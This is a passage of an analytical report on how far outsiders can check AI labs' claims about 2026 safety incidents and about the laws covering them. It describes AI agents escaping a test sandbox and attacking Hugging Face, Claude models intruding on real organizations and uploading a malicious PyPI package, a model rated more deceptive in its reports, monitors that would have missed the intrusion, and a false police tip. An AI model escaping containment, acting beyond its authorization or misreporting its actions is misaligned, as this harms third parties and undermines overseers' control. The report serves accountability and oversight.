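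Customers could check the cancellation for themselves. The test results are OpenAI's own, and outsiders cannot repeat the tests without the model. "More deceptive" is an interpretation, because a model that leaves an action out of its report may be hiding it or may have summarized its work badly. Telling these apart would require the transcripts.

OpenAI gave up sales by cancelling the release, so its admission is more credible than an ordinary claim of good behavior. But it also benefited from looking careful while it was calling for slower AI development. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit but argues that a private company should not decide alone whether a dangerous product reaches the public. Astra failed OpenAI's own standard. If OpenAI published the same two scores for every model, including those that passed, readers could see how strict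 that standard is.

### Resignations and anonymous fears

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) reports that Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Coxon's employment and departure are easy to confirm, but the warning is a forecast and a moral judgment, and no internal document could prove or disprove either. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, but considered current models low-risk. The two may therefore have agreed more about the danger than about how responsibly Anthropic was handling it.

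David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October, calling the company's culture "broken" (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. The Astra cancellation supports the second claim. Robinson was well placed to know which findings had appeared in drafts but not in the published reports. An example of one would give a regulator something to look up, unlike a general description of the culture as "broken".

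On November 24 Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. According to Axios, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found these stronger models hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

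Other evidence supports the claim that the companies hold unreleased models, since METR received the dates on which Anthropic's staff got access to some of them. Someone with the test records could in principle check the claim about containment. The employees' conclusion about release is a judgment, and its weight depends partly on how many people share it. "Many" is vague in a large company. If 3 percent of 5,000 employees hold a view, that is 150 people a reporter could quote.

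OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back. Both replies are about policy and include no test results for outsiders to examine.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had put the agents in a *sandbox*, a closed environment meant to keep them off the open internet. The agents got out through a flaw in JFrog's Artifactory, a program that stores copies of software packages. Fortune (2026) reported that they then took over a service that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left unprotected, and attacked Hugging Face from there.

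Outsiders cannot check a company's account of a private test, but several organizations had records of this attack. Hugging Face supplied dates for it. Fortune quoted a revised passage about Modal, whose "infrastructure was not compromised in any way" because the weak point belonged to its customer. Modal had an interest in that correction, but it could also check its own logs. OpenAI would have been foolish to misstate facts that Hugging Face, Modal or JFrog could contradict.

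Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that two independent research firms published technical reports alongside OpenAI's own on August 26, although OpenAI had still not disclosed everything. A victim's logs can show what the agents did once they reached its systems, but evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew before the attack, and whether they had missed warnings, depends on OpenAI's files.

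### How Anthropic's account of its own incidents changed

On July 30 Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told that it had no internet connection, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, its partner on the tests, had left one open. Anthropic had contacted two of the three victims by July 30, and neither had noticed anything, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Victims can confirm an incident, but they may never discover it unless the company tells them.

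Anthropic published a longer assessment on September 9, which changed the first account in several ways.

| | July 30 | September 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Three | Four |
| Transcripts searched | About 141,000 | About 481 million |
| Explanation | Closer to operational failures; Claude seemed to think the targets were simulated | Biased reasoning and recklessness, as well as the misconfigured tests |

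Anthropic found the fourth incident while collecting transcripts for METR, when it noticed a set that its first search had missed. METR's request for complete files therefore led the company to correct its count before METR had read anything.

More importantly, Anthropic changed its explanation. Claude had repeatedly written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, and in July Anthropic took this at face value. In September the company conceded that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

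To test whether Mythos 5 really thought this was a simulation, Anthropic restarted the model from points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions, and it stopped only when given unambiguous proof.

Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outside researchers can dispute the company's interpretation of it. Anthropic selected the transcript itself, but it picked the one it found most worrying.

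The wider search found the same four incidents and none of similar severity. This is less reassuring than it seems, because a search that misses 30 percent of incidents would still find all four 24 percent of the time. The search also relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that a simpler scan had flagged. In a separate check, Anthropic found that some of its new monitors would have missed the PyPI incident, because the model's reasoning would have led them to treat the targets as simulated.

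The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran its own tests of Mythos 5 and published the result on August 4. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs (21 percent), the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organizations. The institute's report gave the number of both failures and attempts, and Anthropic had not chosen the runs. However, the 21 percent rate does not apply to ordinary users, because the institute had deliberately allowed internet access, asked the model to attack a network, and switched off the safeguards that come with Anthropic's general-release models.

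### The false tip in Philadelphia

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) described less serious cases, including some that involved US government websites. Claude had run commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms, and got around limits on data and web access. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It did not name the organizations, partly because they had asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing their weaknesses.

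The Philadelphia police identified themselves as the department that received a false tip from an Anthropic model. On July 18, Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was the department's site for unsolved murders, where the model filled in the form as if it might have information about a case. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the site's records, which showed that the system had marked it as spam and never forwarded it.

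The police record allowed a better check than any reviewer could make from Anthropic's documents alone. It confirmed that the tip existed and had not misled detectives, so "minimal" was accurate for this case. The public has no such confirmation for the organizations that stayed anonymous.

The police also revealed a delay that Anthropic's phrase left out. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reported that Anthropic notified the department on October 7, 81 days after the tip and longer than the "two-month delay" that police complained of. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) describes their anger that nobody had told them for months. Only Anthropic's internal records could show when it first noticed the tip. If it noticed in July, it was slow to tell the police, and if it noticed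 in October, its monitoring was poor.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53 did not clearly require a report of either the attack on Hugging Face or the false tip. The law requires developers to report a *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Its narrow definition covers stolen or altered model files and loss of control, but only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers catastrophic harm, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, unless a test was designed to provoke this. Lawyers could disagree about whether the last category fits OpenAI's escaped agents, but the Philadelphia tip fits none of the categories.

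| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties from August 2, 2025, with fines from August 2, 2026; models already on sale have until August 2, 2027 |
| What large developers publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | A safety framework and reports similar to California's | A summary of the training data |
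| What authorities receive | Incident reports, and summaries of risk assessments for models in internal use | Incident reports, within 72 hours | Technical documents on request, and reports of serious incidents |
| Penalty for false statements | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Up to 3 percent of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |
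| Staff who report | Protects safety staff who go to the authorities or to managers with power to act | No section of its own; general state labor law applies | EU whistleblower rules apply from August 2, 2026 |

For a developer with $40 billion in yearly sales, an EU fine of 3 percent would be $1.2 billion, or 1,200 times California's maximum for a single violation. The EU can also impose this fine for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request for information. SB 53 gives California no equivalent general power to question developers and fine them for poor answers, so its officials depend more on what developers file.

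The EU rules also protect whistleblowers who go to the press if an earlier report to the authorities brought no proper action in time, or if the public faces an imminent or obvious danger. Employees of US laboratories who work in California cannot count on those rules. Coxon and Robinson gave their warnings in public, and California's AI law protects public disclosures least.

Most of what authorities receive stays confidential. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and its emergency office will publish only an anonymized yearly summary, starting in 2027. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a parliamentary committee chair asked the British government in September what reporting requirements covered incidents like the one at Hugging Face.

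### The European Commission's questions

The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on the most advanced models, sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after the summer's incidents. The companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarized in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the first requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation, and monitoring of how people use the models. One question was whether companies run models in environments the models cannot escape.

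The Commission also wanted to know whether the attacks had affected any EU-based organizations, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). On December 4 Bloomberg, citing unnamed people, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was still assessing the replies. Some October headlines had already described the requests as an investigation. A request for information can lead to an investigation, but it does not mean the Commission suspects a particular breach.

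The incidents may fall outside the Act, which exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. Lawyers quoted in October argued that the exemption covers both companies' tests, but Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

Each side can cite the text of the Act. The exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", and the agents attacked real organizations. But the Act defines such testing as a trial outside a laboratory or simulation, meant to gather data on how a system does its intended job, and OpenAI and Anthropic meant their agents to stay inside a simulation. The dispute is therefore about whether a test keeps its exemption when it goes beyond the conditions its designers planned. If it does, the Act exempts a company from scrutiny just when its containment fails, which seems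 odd for a law about risk. If it doesn't, a laboratory could lose the exemption through an accident it had taken reasonable care to prevent.

Even if the Commission wins this argument, the public may learn little from the companies' replies, because the Act requires officials to treat them as confidential. Readers would have to wait for a decision that quotes the replies.

### The test Anthropic declined

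AISI has no legal power to make a company submit a model, so Anthropic could turn it down in September 2026. Ruberry reported fears in Britain that only Washington would now review the most advanced AI. The Trump administration's security framework was also drawing complaints about a lack of transparency.

The refusal came about a month after the institute published its unflattering results on Mythos 5. The timing is somewhat suspicious, because a company that expects a bad result has a reason to refuse a test. But the institute's tests had let a model act on real systems, and a developer might want that fixed first. Anthropic may also have preferred to deal with its own government. Anthropic's later conduct fits poorly with an attempt to exclude the institute. In October it published its analysis of the Mythos 5 runs at the same time as an independent report appeared on the institute's website.

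The European Commission is in a stronger position because the AI Act allows it to evaluate a model itself and fine a developer that refuses access. That power is most useful for models on the European market. The public at least knows that Anthropic declined the British test, whereas a vetoed METR review could have stayed secret.

### Safety claims beyond anyone's reach

Employees are best able to check claims about a company's conduct, such as whether a promised test took place, whether managers overruled the people who ran it, or what a contract said. They are much less able to prove how dangerous a model is, because their colleagues may interpret the same results differently.

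An outside victim can check a company's account of a particular incident, including its date and the damage. The Hugging Face case also let other firms check how the agents had traveled. Victims cannot explain why a model acted as it did and do not know how many other attacks went unnoticed.

Regulators can compare a developer's published framework with its files and punish false statements about either. They can also ask questions that no employee or victim thought of, but they need a reason to ask, which the incidents provided.

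Claims about the strongest unreleased models are the hardest to check. Staff worry most about these models, but outsiders cannot test them, the EU's power over them is disputed, and California receives only the developers' own summaries of the risk. If an agent is used only inside the company, there may also be no victim who could report harm. Neither a witness nor a document can confirm a developer's claim that such a model would behave well in situations the developer has never tested, because the developer does not know either.

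### How the claims fared

| Claim | What later evidence showed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit papers threatened leavers' shares | OpenAI apologized and released most former staff from the promise | Upheld |
| Altman did not know about the threat | His signature was on company documents with similar powers, which does not prove that he had read them closely | Unresolved |
| GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor | Jain confirmed worse scores on two tests; the transcripts are private | Unresolved |
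| OpenAI and Anthropic cannot safely release their strongest models | Employees disagree, and outsiders cannot test the models | Unresolved |
| Claude's attacks in testing were closer to operational failures | Anthropic later found a fourth incident and blamed biased reasoning and recklessness too | Revised |
| The false tip in Philadelphia had minimal impact | Police found it marked as spam in their own records | Upheld |
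| The European Commission had opened investigations by October 2026 | It had sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies in December | Revised |
| The AI Act's research exemption covers the summer's incidents | Lawyers and the Commission's reported position conflict, and no court has ruled | Unresolved |
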